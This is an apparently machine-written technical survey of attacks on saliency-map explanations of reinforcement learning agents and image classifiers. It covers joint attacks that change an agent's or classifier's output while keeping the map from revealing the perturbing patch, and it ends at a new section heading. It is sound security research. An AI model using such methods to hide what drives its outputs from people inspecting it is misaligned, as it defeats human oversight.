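# Universal adversarial perturbations against explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents

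## Reinforcement learning agents, saliency maps and universal perturbations

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The trained network is often good at its task but hard to inspect. To understand why it chose an action, researchers commonly use a saliency map, which scores each part of the input, such as each pixel of a video-game frame, by how much it mattered to that choice. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input designed to make a network fail, and it is universal if the same change works on many different inputs. The security question is whether an attacker can add one small change to frame after frame that spoils the agent's choices and also keeps the saliency map from revealing the change.

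*Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations* (Huai, Sun and colleagues, 2020) shows a frame from the Atari game Pong in which an agent that should move its paddle down moves it up because of a patch in the top-left corner of the screen. The saliency map for that move highlights other parts of the frame, so a person who consulted it to find out why the paddle went the wrong way would have no reason to look at the corner. As far as Huai, Sun and colleagues knew, nobody had attacked the explanations of reinforcement learning agents before.

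### How an agent chooses an action

In reinforcement learning, an agent and an environment take turns. At time step $t$, the agent receives a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and the next state. In an Atari game, the action is a joystick direction or a button, and the reward is the change in score. The input is usually the last few frames on the screen, since a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) fed their agents four frames at a time in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*.

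The state is the actual situation in the game, while the observation is what the agent receives, which may contain less information. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses "observation" only for that partial case, while most papers on Atari agents write $s$ for both. The distinction is important when there is an attacker, who changes the image sent to the agent but not the positions of the ball and paddles.

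The agent's rule for turning observations into actions is its policy, $\pi$. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau-t} r_\tau$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Huai and colleagues set it to 0.99, at which a point scored a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point scored at once. The Q-value of an action is the return one can expect from taking that action in a given state and following the policy afterwards:

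$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a, \pi]$$

The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average of its Q-values over the actions the policy would take. The advantage of action $a$, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better or worse $a$ is than what the policy does on average.

Two training methods produced most of the agents in this literature. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes in the frames and outputs one Q-value for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the largest. During training, each estimate $Q(s,a)$ moves towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state, as estimated by an older, frozen copy of the network. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) trains one network with two kinds of output. The "actor" gives a probability for each action and the "critic" estimates $V$. A softmax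 function turns the actor's raw outputs, called logits, into these probabilities. The agent can then sample an action from them or take the most likely one, as in Huai and colleagues' formulation. If the agent takes the most likely action under A3C, then under both methods a change to the frame alters the action once a different action has the largest Q-value or probability.

### Four ways to draw a saliency map

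All four methods below are post-hoc, meaning they explain a trained agent without changing its parameters. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them cited saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. It also tested such claims, with no attacker involved.

**Gradient saliency** starts from the fact that a network, however complicated, is roughly linear close to any one input. Near a frame $s_0$ one can write

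$$Q(s,a) \approx w^\top s + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

so that $w$ has one entry per pixel, and the entry says how fast the Q-value would change if that pixel got slightly brighter. Pixels with large entries score high. The computation takes one backward pass through the network, and so it requires the network's parameters. Huai and colleagues use the same derivative with the policy's output in place of the Q-value, $\partial \pi(s_t,a_t)/\partial s_t$. (They describe the method as combining gradients with class activation maps, a technique that draws on a network's inner layers, but the formula they print is the plain derivative.) Raw gradients tend to be speckled, and a common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the frame. It is still in use on agents: *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement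 Learning* (2025) averages over 20 copies, with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

**Jacobian saliency** is nearly the same as gradient saliency, differing mainly in which output one differentiates and whether one drops the sign. The Jacobian of a network is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) built a Q-network that estimates the state value and the advantages in two separate streams, and drew a map for each stream from its own derivatives. For the value stream, the score of a pixel is the absolute value $|\partial V(s)/\partial s|$. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score counter. The advantage map was mostly blank until a car was immediately ahead, which makes sense because the choice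 of steering hardly matters on an empty road. Huai and colleagues used only these two methods in their experiments.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) criticised both gradient methods because the gradient, the direction in pixel space that changes the output fastest, usually leads away from anything that looks like a game frame. The map then accurately describes how the output responds to changes that the game never produces. The other two methods avoid this problem by making a change that a person can recognise and measuring its effect on the output.

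**Object masking**, from Iyer and colleagues, removes whole objects. A template matcher slides small reference pictures (a ghost, a pellet) across the frame to find the objects. For each one, the method paints over it with background colour to get a new frame $s_o$, and computes

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here the sign of $w$ matters. If $w$ is positive, the Q-value falls when the object disappears, so the object is good for the agent. A negative $w$ marks a bad object, such as a ghost about to catch Ms. Pacman. With $k$ objects the authors count $2k$ forward passes, but $k+1$ would be enough because the unmasked frame is the same each time. The method needs only the network's outputs, but someone has to supply the templates. It also scores only what the matcher finds, so a strange patch that matches no template gets no score.

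**Perturbation saliency by local blurring** is the method of Greydanus and colleagues. To score the location $(i,j)$ in frame $I_t$, they mix the frame with a blurred copy of itself, $B_t$, so that the blur shows only around that spot:

$$\tilde{I}_t = I_t + M_{ij} \odot (B_t - I_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $M_{ij}$ is a soft round spot of weights between 0 and 1, largest at $(i,j)$ and fading outwards with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The score is half the squared change in the actor's logits $\pi_u$:

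$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\|^2$$

where $I'_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames with only the latest one blurred. Putting the critic's estimate $V$ in place of the logits gives a second map, for the value. If the spot covers the ball in Pong, the blur smears the ball out and the network has less to go on about where it is. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel of an 80 × 80 frame, which comes to 256 blurred copies per frame, and enlarged the result to full size. Like object masking, this needs outputs and no gradients. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) sets it beside three relatives (one of them blacks out patches, another uses random masks) and writes the scores in terms of the agent's Q-values alone. Blurring has a blind spot of its own, in that a stretch of flat colour looks the same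 after a blur and therefore scores close to zero, whatever the network makes of the colour.

### Reading one frame

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. In one frame, the ball is approaching the agent's paddle on the right of the screen. The saliency map for the policy colours very little besides the agent's paddle, and barely colours the ball.

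The map shows only that blurring the paddle changes the logits a lot and blurring the ball hardly changes them. The authors interpret this to mean that the agent has overfitted to this one opponent: the ball and the opponent move in a fully predictable way, so the agent has no need to check them in every frame. That may well be right, but the formula blurs only the latest frame, and this agent has a memory that carries information over from earlier frames. The ball would therefore also score low if the network still held its recent path in memory. The authors studied memory separately by shrinking it by 1% and observing the policy. They found it most important just before the ball meets the paddle, though they call the result preliminary. In a second frame, after the kill shot, when neither paddle can change the outcome, the map highlights only the ball.

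Someone trying to catch an attacker would read a saliency map in the same way. If a patch in the corner changed the logits, the map should highlight that corner. This expectation has some support, since Greydanus and colleagues could tell from their maps which agents had learned to rely on "hint pixels" planted at the top of the frame.

### Perturbations, budgets and access

Researchers developed the theory of adversarial perturbations on image classifiers. Let $\hat{k}(x)$ be the label that a classifier gives to image $x$. A perturbation $v$ fools the classifier on $x$ if $\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)$. Replacing the whole image could also achieve this, so the attacker must stay within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel ($\|v\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$). Some papers limit the Euclidean length of $v$ instead, which allows large changes to a few pixels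 if the rest stay the same. The attacker may also have to keep the changes within a mask, a fixed region of the frame such as a corner.

An ordinary adversarial perturbation fits one image, and for the next image the attacker starts again from scratch. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked for a single $v$ that works on nearly everything. For images $x$ from a distribution $\mu$, their two conditions are

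$$\|v\|_p \leq \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(v) \geq 1 - \rho$$

where $p$ says which norm is meant and $\rho$ is the share of images that the attacker is willing to miss. $F(v)$ is the fooling rate, the probability that $v$ fools the classifier on an image drawn at random from $\mu$. In practice one estimates it by counting, over a set of test images, how many change label once $v$ is added. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their perturbations from 10,000 images and tried them on 50,000 others. With a budget of 10 per pixel, against a brightest pixel of about 250 in an average image, the fooling rate on six well-known classifiers ran from 77.8% to 93.7%. Once $v$ exists, attacking a new image takes one addition.

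The definition carries over to an agent if the chosen action replaces the label, so that the fooling rate is the share of observations on which the perturbation changes the action. This rate does not measure harm, because in many frames, such as an empty road in Enduro, one action is as good as another. The definition also assumes a fixed distribution $\mu$. A classifier's answers do not affect its next test image, but an agent that makes a wrong move reaches frames it would otherwise never have seen, and the perturbation has to work on those too.

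Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, chiefly its parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) also includes the training data in white-box knowledge. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Huai and colleagues assume a white-box attacker. Someone inspecting the model also needs its parameters to compute gradient or Jacobian maps, but needs only its outputs for maps based on masking or blurring.

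### Attacks on explanations, and attacks that use them

Papers in this area use "saliency" and "attack" together to describe three different kinds of work, and results for one kind are weak evidence about the others.

An explanation-only attack changes the saliency map without changing the output. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), showed with image classifiers that two nearly identical pictures with the same predicted label can have very different maps. They add that this does not mean the saliency method is broken, because the new map may correctly describe the network's sensitivity at the changed input.

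A joint attack makes a model's output wrong while keeping the saliency map from showing why. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard adversarial images fooled their classifiers, but anyone who inspected the maps could easily pick those images out. Their own attack, ADV², therefore changed the label while keeping the map close to that of the clean image. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) does the same with one perturbation for many images. *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) uses a universal perturbation that changes the label of only one chosen category, and *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) presents a joint attack with black-box access. All four attacks target image classifiers,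 while the Pong patch of Huai and colleagues is a joint attack on an agent.

Other attacks use an explanation to decide what to perturb, rather than to deceive the people who read it. The oldest well-known example is the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, which attacks classifiers by computing a saliency map to find the pixels most worth changing. It reached 97% success while altering about 4% of the input features, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). Despite its name, it targets the classifier rather than the saliency map. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes similar attacks on agents. One used saliency to perturb the observations of a single team member, which lowered the whole team's reward. Another found the time steps at which a winning agent's actions mattered most and forced bad actions there, and later work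 substantially reduced reward by attacking 10% of the steps. Such attacks do more damage when the explanation is more faithful, whereas deceptive attacks aim to produce a misleading map.

### Measuring how far two maps agree

To report that an attack changed a map, or managed not to, one needs a number for the similarity of two maps. Top-k overlap takes the $k$ highest-scored features of each map, $T_k(I_1)$ and $T_k(I_2)$, and gives the share they have in common:

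$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|T_k(I_1) \cap T_k(I_2)|}{k}$$

Huai and colleagues use $k = 706$ on frames of 84 × 84 pixels, which is the top tenth of the map. Two unrelated maps would share about 10% of their top pixels by chance, so an overlap near 10% counts as low. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), a study of text models, uses the top half of the words, which gives a chance level of about 50%. It also compares the full order of the scores with a rank correlation, setting negative values to zero.

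Intersection over union (IoU) keeps the features above a threshold in each map, then divides the number kept in both maps by the number kept in at least one. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that do not overlap. If two regions of equal size share a fraction $o$ of their features, their IoU is $o/(2-o)$. Maps that share half their top features therefore have an IoU of only 1/3, so overlap and IoU figures should not be compared directly. Other papers report a distance between the maps. Zhang and colleagues sum the differences over all pixels, while *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* reports the largest difference at any one pixel.

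Whether high overlap with the original map is good for the attacker depends on the attack. An explanation-only attack succeeds when the overlap is low, while the joint attacks on classifiers aim for a high IoU, since a map that looks like the clean one raises no suspicion. For a patch in the corner of a game frame, neither top-k overlap nor IoU directly measures whether the map hides the patch. Huai and colleagues' attack minimizes the saliency inside the patch, and a map can keep the patch dark without resembling the clean map. A map can also overlap heavily with the clean one while exposing the patch. Suppose the patch is 10 × 10 pixels, none of them among the 706 most salient in the clean map, and the attack makes all 100 the most salient while the other pixels keep their relative order. The top-706 overlap would still be 606 out of 706, about 86%, even though the patch is the brightest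 part of the map.

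## How a small input change alters a saliency map

A network can give the same output for two nearly identical inputs and still have very different gradients at them. The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ is a simple example. At (1.01, 1.00) its value is 1.01, and its gradient is (1, 0) because a slight change in $x_2$ does not affect the output. At (1.00, 1.01) the value is still 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1) because only $x_2$ matters. Each input changed by only 0.01, yet a gradient saliency map would attribute the output entirely to $x_1$ at the first point and entirely to $x_2$ at the second. Each map correctly describes the function at its own point.

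Image classifiers and Atari agents commonly contain thousands of similar switches because their layers use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network's output consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of saliency methods, describes the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant. A small step across a kink barely changes the output but can change the gradient abruptly.

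### The role of curvature

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber et al., 2019) gives a more general account. The inputs that give the winning class the same score $c$ form a surface $S$. If an image has $d$ pixel values, $S$ has $d-1$ dimensions, and the gradient of the score at each point is perpendicular to it. An attacker can move an input along $S$ without changing the score, but the gradient changes direction where $S$ bends. For the max function with $c = 1.01$, $S$ is two straight lines that meet at a right angle, and the two points above lie one on each line.

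To measure the bending, Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth relative called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

A large $\beta$ makes it almost identical to ReLU, and a small $\beta$ rounds off the kink. For a softplus network, they prove that

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \leq |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \leq \beta C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby points on $S$, and $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1. The distance $d_g$ is measured along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. (The theorem also assumes that the gradient does not shrink to zero nearby.)

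Replacing the ReLU in $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ with softplus shows the effect of $\beta$. With $\beta = 100$, the gradient is about (0.73, 0.27) at the first point and (0.27, 0.73) at the second. With $\beta = 1$, it is close to (0.5, 0.5) at both, so the map hardly changes between the two points. Smoothing defences are based on this effect.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on how far the map can change, and does not predict how much a particular attack will change it. It gives no limit for a real ReLU network, where $\beta$ is in effect infinite. The distance along a curved surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two images, so images that look the same may be far enough apart on $S$ to have unrelated maps.

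### Why large inputs are easier to attack

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, explains the same weakness with second derivatives. If an attacker adds a small $\delta$ to the input, the gradient changes by roughly $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the score. In a purely linear model $H$ is zero and the map never changes. In a model with a single nonlinear unit, $g(w^\top x)$, an attacker who pushes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes every importance score by the relative amount

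$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1\, \frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

If the Euclidean length of $w$ is fixed, the sum $\|w\|_1$ can grow with the square root of the number of inputs. This root is about 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image, 168 for four stacked 84 × 84 Atari frames, and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. This fits the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues, in which small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than larger ImageNet images.

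In the one-unit model, however, every score changes by the same proportion, so the map becomes stronger or weaker but keeps its pattern. To change the pattern, the network needs several units with different weights, as in the max example, so that one can take over from another. The one-unit model is also sensitive to changes in only one direction, and moving the input in that direction changes both the output and the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues show that in a two-layer network, the direction that most changes the gradient can differ from the one that most changes the output. They also measured the angle between the most damaging directions for the map and for the prediction on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and describe the two as orthogonal. An attacker can therefore change the map without changing the prediction much.

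### Changing the map and keeping the output

Ghorbani and colleagues' explanation-only attack starts with a clean image $x_0$ and its map $I(x_0)$, with the scores scaled to sum to one. The attacker chooses a number $D$ that grows as the map gets worse. The paper uses three:

- In the top-k attack, $D$ is minus the total score of the $k$ pixels that were most important at the start.
- In the mass-centre attack, $D$ is the distance by which the map's centre of mass has moved.
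- In the targeted attack, $D$ is the total score inside a region the attacker has picked, such as a cloud above a truck.

The attack then repeats one step:

$$x^{(p)} = \text{clip}_\varepsilon\left[x^{(p-1)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x D\right)\right]$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases $D$. Clipping then moves any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit, which makes this a projected gradient method. Ghorbani and colleagues took 300 steps with $\alpha = 0.5$. Because $D$ does not constrain the label, they then chose the image with the largest $D$ among those of the 300 that still had the original label.

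ReLU networks are an obstacle to this attack. The map is already a first derivative, so the gradient of $D$ requires second derivatives, which in a ReLU network are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they do not exist. At (1.01, 1.00) the max function has the map (1, 0), and it has the same map at every point close by, so the gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore compute the steps on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, then test the finished image on the original. In the max example, the softplus copy has a nonzero gradient, which the attacker can follow by lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$. Dombrowski and colleagues also use softplus, and raise $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the attack so that the copy gradually becomes more like the original network. Raising $\beta$ gave slightly better results, but they say it is not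 essential.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 ImageNet images on the SqueezeNet classifier, using plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to make the saliency maps. The top-k and mass-centre attacks greatly reduced the overlap between the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after the attack, while the labels stayed the same. But when they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. A low overlap after an attack is therefore partly due to the instability of the maps themselves. The attacks also changed the overall shape of the map, which random noise did not substantially change. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

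Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made the map match a picture of their choice, $h^t$. They minimized

$$\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2$$

in which the second term keeps all the network's outputs close to their original values, not just the label. They gave an image of a dog the saliency map of a cat, and made another map spell out that it had been manipulated. On a classifier called VGG-16, they ran the attack on 100 images for each of six saliency methods, three of them based on gradients and three on rules for passing relevance backwards through the layers. The label never changed, the median change in the outputs was around 0.001, and the new maps closely resembled their targets. Three other architectures gave comparable results. Random noise could not produce a specific target map, so this is stronger evidence of control than a low overlap. None of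 the six methods works by covering parts of the image.

### Changing the output and controlling the map

In a joint attack the output must change. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, builds its attack, ADV², around the objective

$$\min_x\; -\log f_{c_t}(x) + \lambda\,\|g(x; f) - m_t\|_2^2 \qquad \text{subject to } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$$

The first term raises the probability of the wrong class $c_t$ that the attacker wants. The second moves the saliency map $g(x; f)$ towards a chosen map $m_t$, usually that of the clean image, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attack again uses projected gradient steps. Optimizing both terms from the start was often inefficient, so Zhang and colleagues first ran an ordinary attack (for example, for 400 steps) to reach the wrong class, and only then began to move the map towards $m_t$.

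They adapted the attack to four kinds of map:

- **Gradient maps** need a smooth substitute for ReLU, as before. Zhang and colleagues smooth the derivative of ReLU during the backward pass. Their printed formula jumps at zero, but it has a non-zero slope on either side, which is what the attack needs.
- **Class activation maps (CAM)** come from the last convolutional layer, a coarse grid of detectors. The method adds up the detectors' activity at each position, weighted by how much each detector counts towards the class. An attacker can differentiate this directly.
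- **Mask maps** come from a search for a small part of the image whose replacement with noise lowers the class probability. Since each map is the result of its own search, the attack alternates between updating the mask and updating the image.
- **RTS maps** come from a second network trained to predict the important region in one pass. Here the attacker also had to imitate the target class in that network's inner layers.

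Zhang and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images on two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. The attack made the classifiers predict the chosen wrong class in 96% to 100% of cases, about as often as an ordinary attack that ignores the saliency map. For all four saliency methods, the resulting maps had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5 with the maps of the unaltered images. For mask maps on ResNet-50, the IoU was 0.65, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary attack, and for RTS it was 0.93, compared with 0.29. On a competition-winning classifier for skin lesions, the IoU exceeded 0.62 for every method.

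To test how freely an attacker can choose the map, they also used target maps unrelated to the image, each with a random rectangle or circle of high scores on an otherwise blank map. The classifier still output the wrong class in at least 99% of cases, but control over the map depended on the saliency method. With CAM, the resulting map differed from the target by an average of 0.04 per pixel and from the clean map by 0.50. With gradient maps, the figures were 0.10 and 0.16, so the result was only somewhat closer to the target than to the clean map.

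### A patch that hides itself

A map changed by an explanation-only attack may still be correct, as Ghorbani and colleagues point out. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) avoids this problem by letting the attacker change only a 64 × 64 pixel square in the corner of a 224 × 224 image, about 8.2% of its area, with no limit on how much those pixels change. If the classifier then labels a bulldog as a soccer ball, the square must be the cause, and a reliable map should highlight it. Huai and colleagues' Pong patch allows the same test for an agent.

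The map they attack is Grad-CAM, a version of CAM that works for more architectures. For each detector $k$ in a late layer, it averages the derivative of the class score over all positions to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, and then computes

$$G_{ij}^c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

where $A_{ij}^k$ is the detector's activity at position $(i,j)$. The attacker minimizes the usual loss for the target class plus $\lambda$ times the share of $G$ that falls inside the patch. Subramanya and colleagues call this share the energy ratio. A completely even map would put 8.2% of its energy there.

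| Classifier and patch | Target class reached | Map energy inside patch |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19, ordinary patch | 99.98% | 76.3% |
| VGG19, hidden patch | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary patch | 100% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-34, hidden patch | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121, ordinary patch | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| DenseNet-121, hidden patch | 93.6% | 5.3% |

The VGG19 figures come from 50,000 images and the others from 5,000. In all three classifiers, the patch's share of the map ends up no larger than its share of the image, but the attack succeeds less often. This drop seems to come from requiring one particular wrong class. When any wrong class counted as a success, the hidden patch on VGG19 left only 0.05% of labels unchanged, within 0.01 percentage points of an ordinary patch, and its share of the map fell from 50.9% to 2.6%. Subramanya and colleagues also attacked a classifier trained to give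 better Grad-CAM maps. The patch's share fell from 37.9% to 3.2%, and the success rate did not drop.

A conspicuously dark corner might reveal the patch, so another version of the attack keeps the patch in the top-left corner and draws the map towards the top-right one. It reached the target 83.5% of the time, with 15% of the map's energy inside the patch. That is nearly twice the patch's share of the image, so the more natural-looking map concealed the patch less well. The attack also has a universal form, in which a single patch is trained for many images. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* later pursued this form with changes spread across the whole image.

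Two features of Grad-CAM help explain how it can fail to highlight a patch. Each position in the late layer responds to a wide area of the image, so a patch can act through positions outside its corner. The map also follows the score of a single class, a weakness that *DiffGradCAM* (2025) criticises in class activation methods generally. The predicted class depends on how the scores compare, so a patch can cause the target class to be predicted by lowering the scores of other classes, and a map of the target's score does not show this.

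### Why the two aims conflict, and why an attacker can still meet both

The conflict is easiest to see with integrated gradients. For each pixel, this method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the actual image, then multiplies that average by the change in the pixel. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. If an attack raises the probability of a class from 0.01 to 0.99, the scores for that class must rise by 0.98 in total, so its map must change. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this rule, in which the output never increases by more than the total absolute change in the map. They suggest that plain gradient maps are protected in a similar way, because it is hard to use the gradient to change the prediction while leaving the gradient intact. This would explain why gradient maps had the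 lowest IoU of their four methods.

But the rule does not constrain the attacker much. A total of 0.98 spread over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image is about 0.00002 per pixel, too little to see. The rule also compares two maps of the same class, while a person inspecting the system would normally look at the map for whichever class the network has just predicted. They would compare a map for "bulldog" before the attack with a map for "soccer ball" after it. If both predictions had a probability of 0.99, the two totals could be equal, and the rule would allow identical maps. The same applies to an agent if the map explains the Q-value of whichever action it chose.

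The attacker also has many possible images to choose from. A colour image of this size has 150,528 values, and the wrong label only requires that one score exceed the others. Zhang and colleagues call this freedom the prediction-interpretation gap. A saliency map captures only one aspect of what the network does, so the attacker has to keep only that aspect looking normal. Someone who can retrain the model has similar freedom, since *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a function's values on the data do not determine its derivatives in directions that lead away from the data.

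### Which maps resist which attacks

If this explanation is right, an image made to attack one kind of map should often fail against another. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50. The table gives the average difference per pixel between the attacked map and the clean one, so a low number means the attack is well hidden.

| Map inspected | Attack on gradient maps | Attack on CAM | Attack on mask maps | Attack on RTS maps | Ordinary attack |
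|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Mask map | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS map | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

In every row, the attack designed for that map is by far the best hidden. Most of the others are about as noticeable as the ordinary attack, and an image designed to hide the attack on mask maps stands out more than three times as much on an RTS map as an ordinary adversarial image does. Checking a second kind of map would therefore often have revealed these attacks, though an attacker who expects this check can include that map in the attack's objective.

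Plain gradient maps come out differently in the two types of attack. They are very easy to disturb, since even random noise removes most of the top pixels, but in the joint attack they were the hardest to steer towards a particular picture. Class activation maps were easy to steer, both with changes across the whole image and with a patch. (*Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes Grad-CAM among the methods that Ghorbani's and Dombrowski's groups manipulated, but neither attacked it. The evidence against Grad-CAM comes from Subramanya and colleagues.)

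Maps made by covering or blurring regions have an advantage over gradients against explanation-only attacks. Each score is the difference between the output with a region visible and the output with it covered. If a small perturbation can change each output by at most $\eta$, no score can change by more than $2\eta$. Gradients have no such limit. In the max example, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 0.01 at the first point and by nothing at the second, so both maps would look almost blank on a fixed colour scale. If the software rescales each map to its brightest pixel, however, the flip looks as complete as it did with gradients. The limit is also of little use in a joint attack, where a small perturbation changes the output a lot.

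The experiments on covering parts of the image are less complete. Subramanya and colleagues took patches designed to keep Grad-CAM from highlighting them and tested them on a second kind of map, made by sliding a small black box across the image and recording how far the score falls at each position. The patch's share of this map fell from 80.4% to 31.6%. They present this as successful transfer, but 31.6% is still nearly four times the patch's share of the area, and an inspector might well notice it. They did not design a patch against the sliding box. Zhang and colleagues did attack mask maps directly and reached an IoU of 0.65, so an attacker who targets maps made by covering parts of the image may still succeed. Neither group attacked the local blurring that Greydanus and colleagues use on Atari agents.

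### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The attacks by the groups of Ghorbani, Zhang, Subramanya and Dombrowski date from 2017 to 2019 and target convolutional image classifiers. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, show that an explanation-only attack can work without a long series of steps or access to the network's weights, using only its predictions and saliency maps. For a picture of a dog, they find the class the network ranks second, say "cat", and take the cat image it classifies with the highest confidence. They then use that image's saliency map to select its most important pixel values and blend these into the dog picture with a weight of 3% to 15%.

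Pesce and colleagues tested the perturbation on plain gradients, integrated gradients and a variant of DeepLIFT. It changed the maps more than Gaussian noise of comparable strength did on both a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer, and the effect was larger on the transformer. The procedure needs no second derivatives, so ReLU activations pose no obstacle. Unlike the method of Dombrowski and colleagues, however, it can only disturb the map and cannot make it show a chosen picture.

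The results are more mixed for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacks maps that show how similar each square of an image is to a given phrase. Its method, X-Shift, tries to move the highlighted area to an irrelevant part of the picture, for example from a bench to the ground, while CLIP still answers "bench". The probabilities changed by at most 0.004. On ImageNet, the IoU between the old and new maps was 0.45 to 0.55, which means that they still shared 62% to 71% of their top squares if the highlighted regions were equal in size. On Flickr30k, the IoU was 0.73 to 0.87, and the maps shared 84% to 93%. Most of the highlighted area on Flickr30k therefore stayed where it was, although the paper describes the effect as systematic redirection. The paper also describes the attack as needing no access to the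 model's parameters, but X-Shift computes gradients through the model at every step.

How a network is trained also affects its saliency map. Adversarial training shows the network perturbed images as it learns, to make its predictions harder to change. It also tends to produce sparser gradient maps. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) traces this to a hidden penalty on the average size of the gradient, which pushes many entries towards zero. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), the maps of adversarially trained networks were also steadier under Gaussian noise, but sometimes still brittle. The older figures, including the large effect of random noise, may therefore overstate how unstable these networks' maps are. However, steadiness under random noise is a weaker property than resistance to an attacker. A penalty on the gradient's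 size also doesn't directly limit how quickly the gradient changes direction, which the curvature bound depends on.

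## Why one perturbation can work on many inputs

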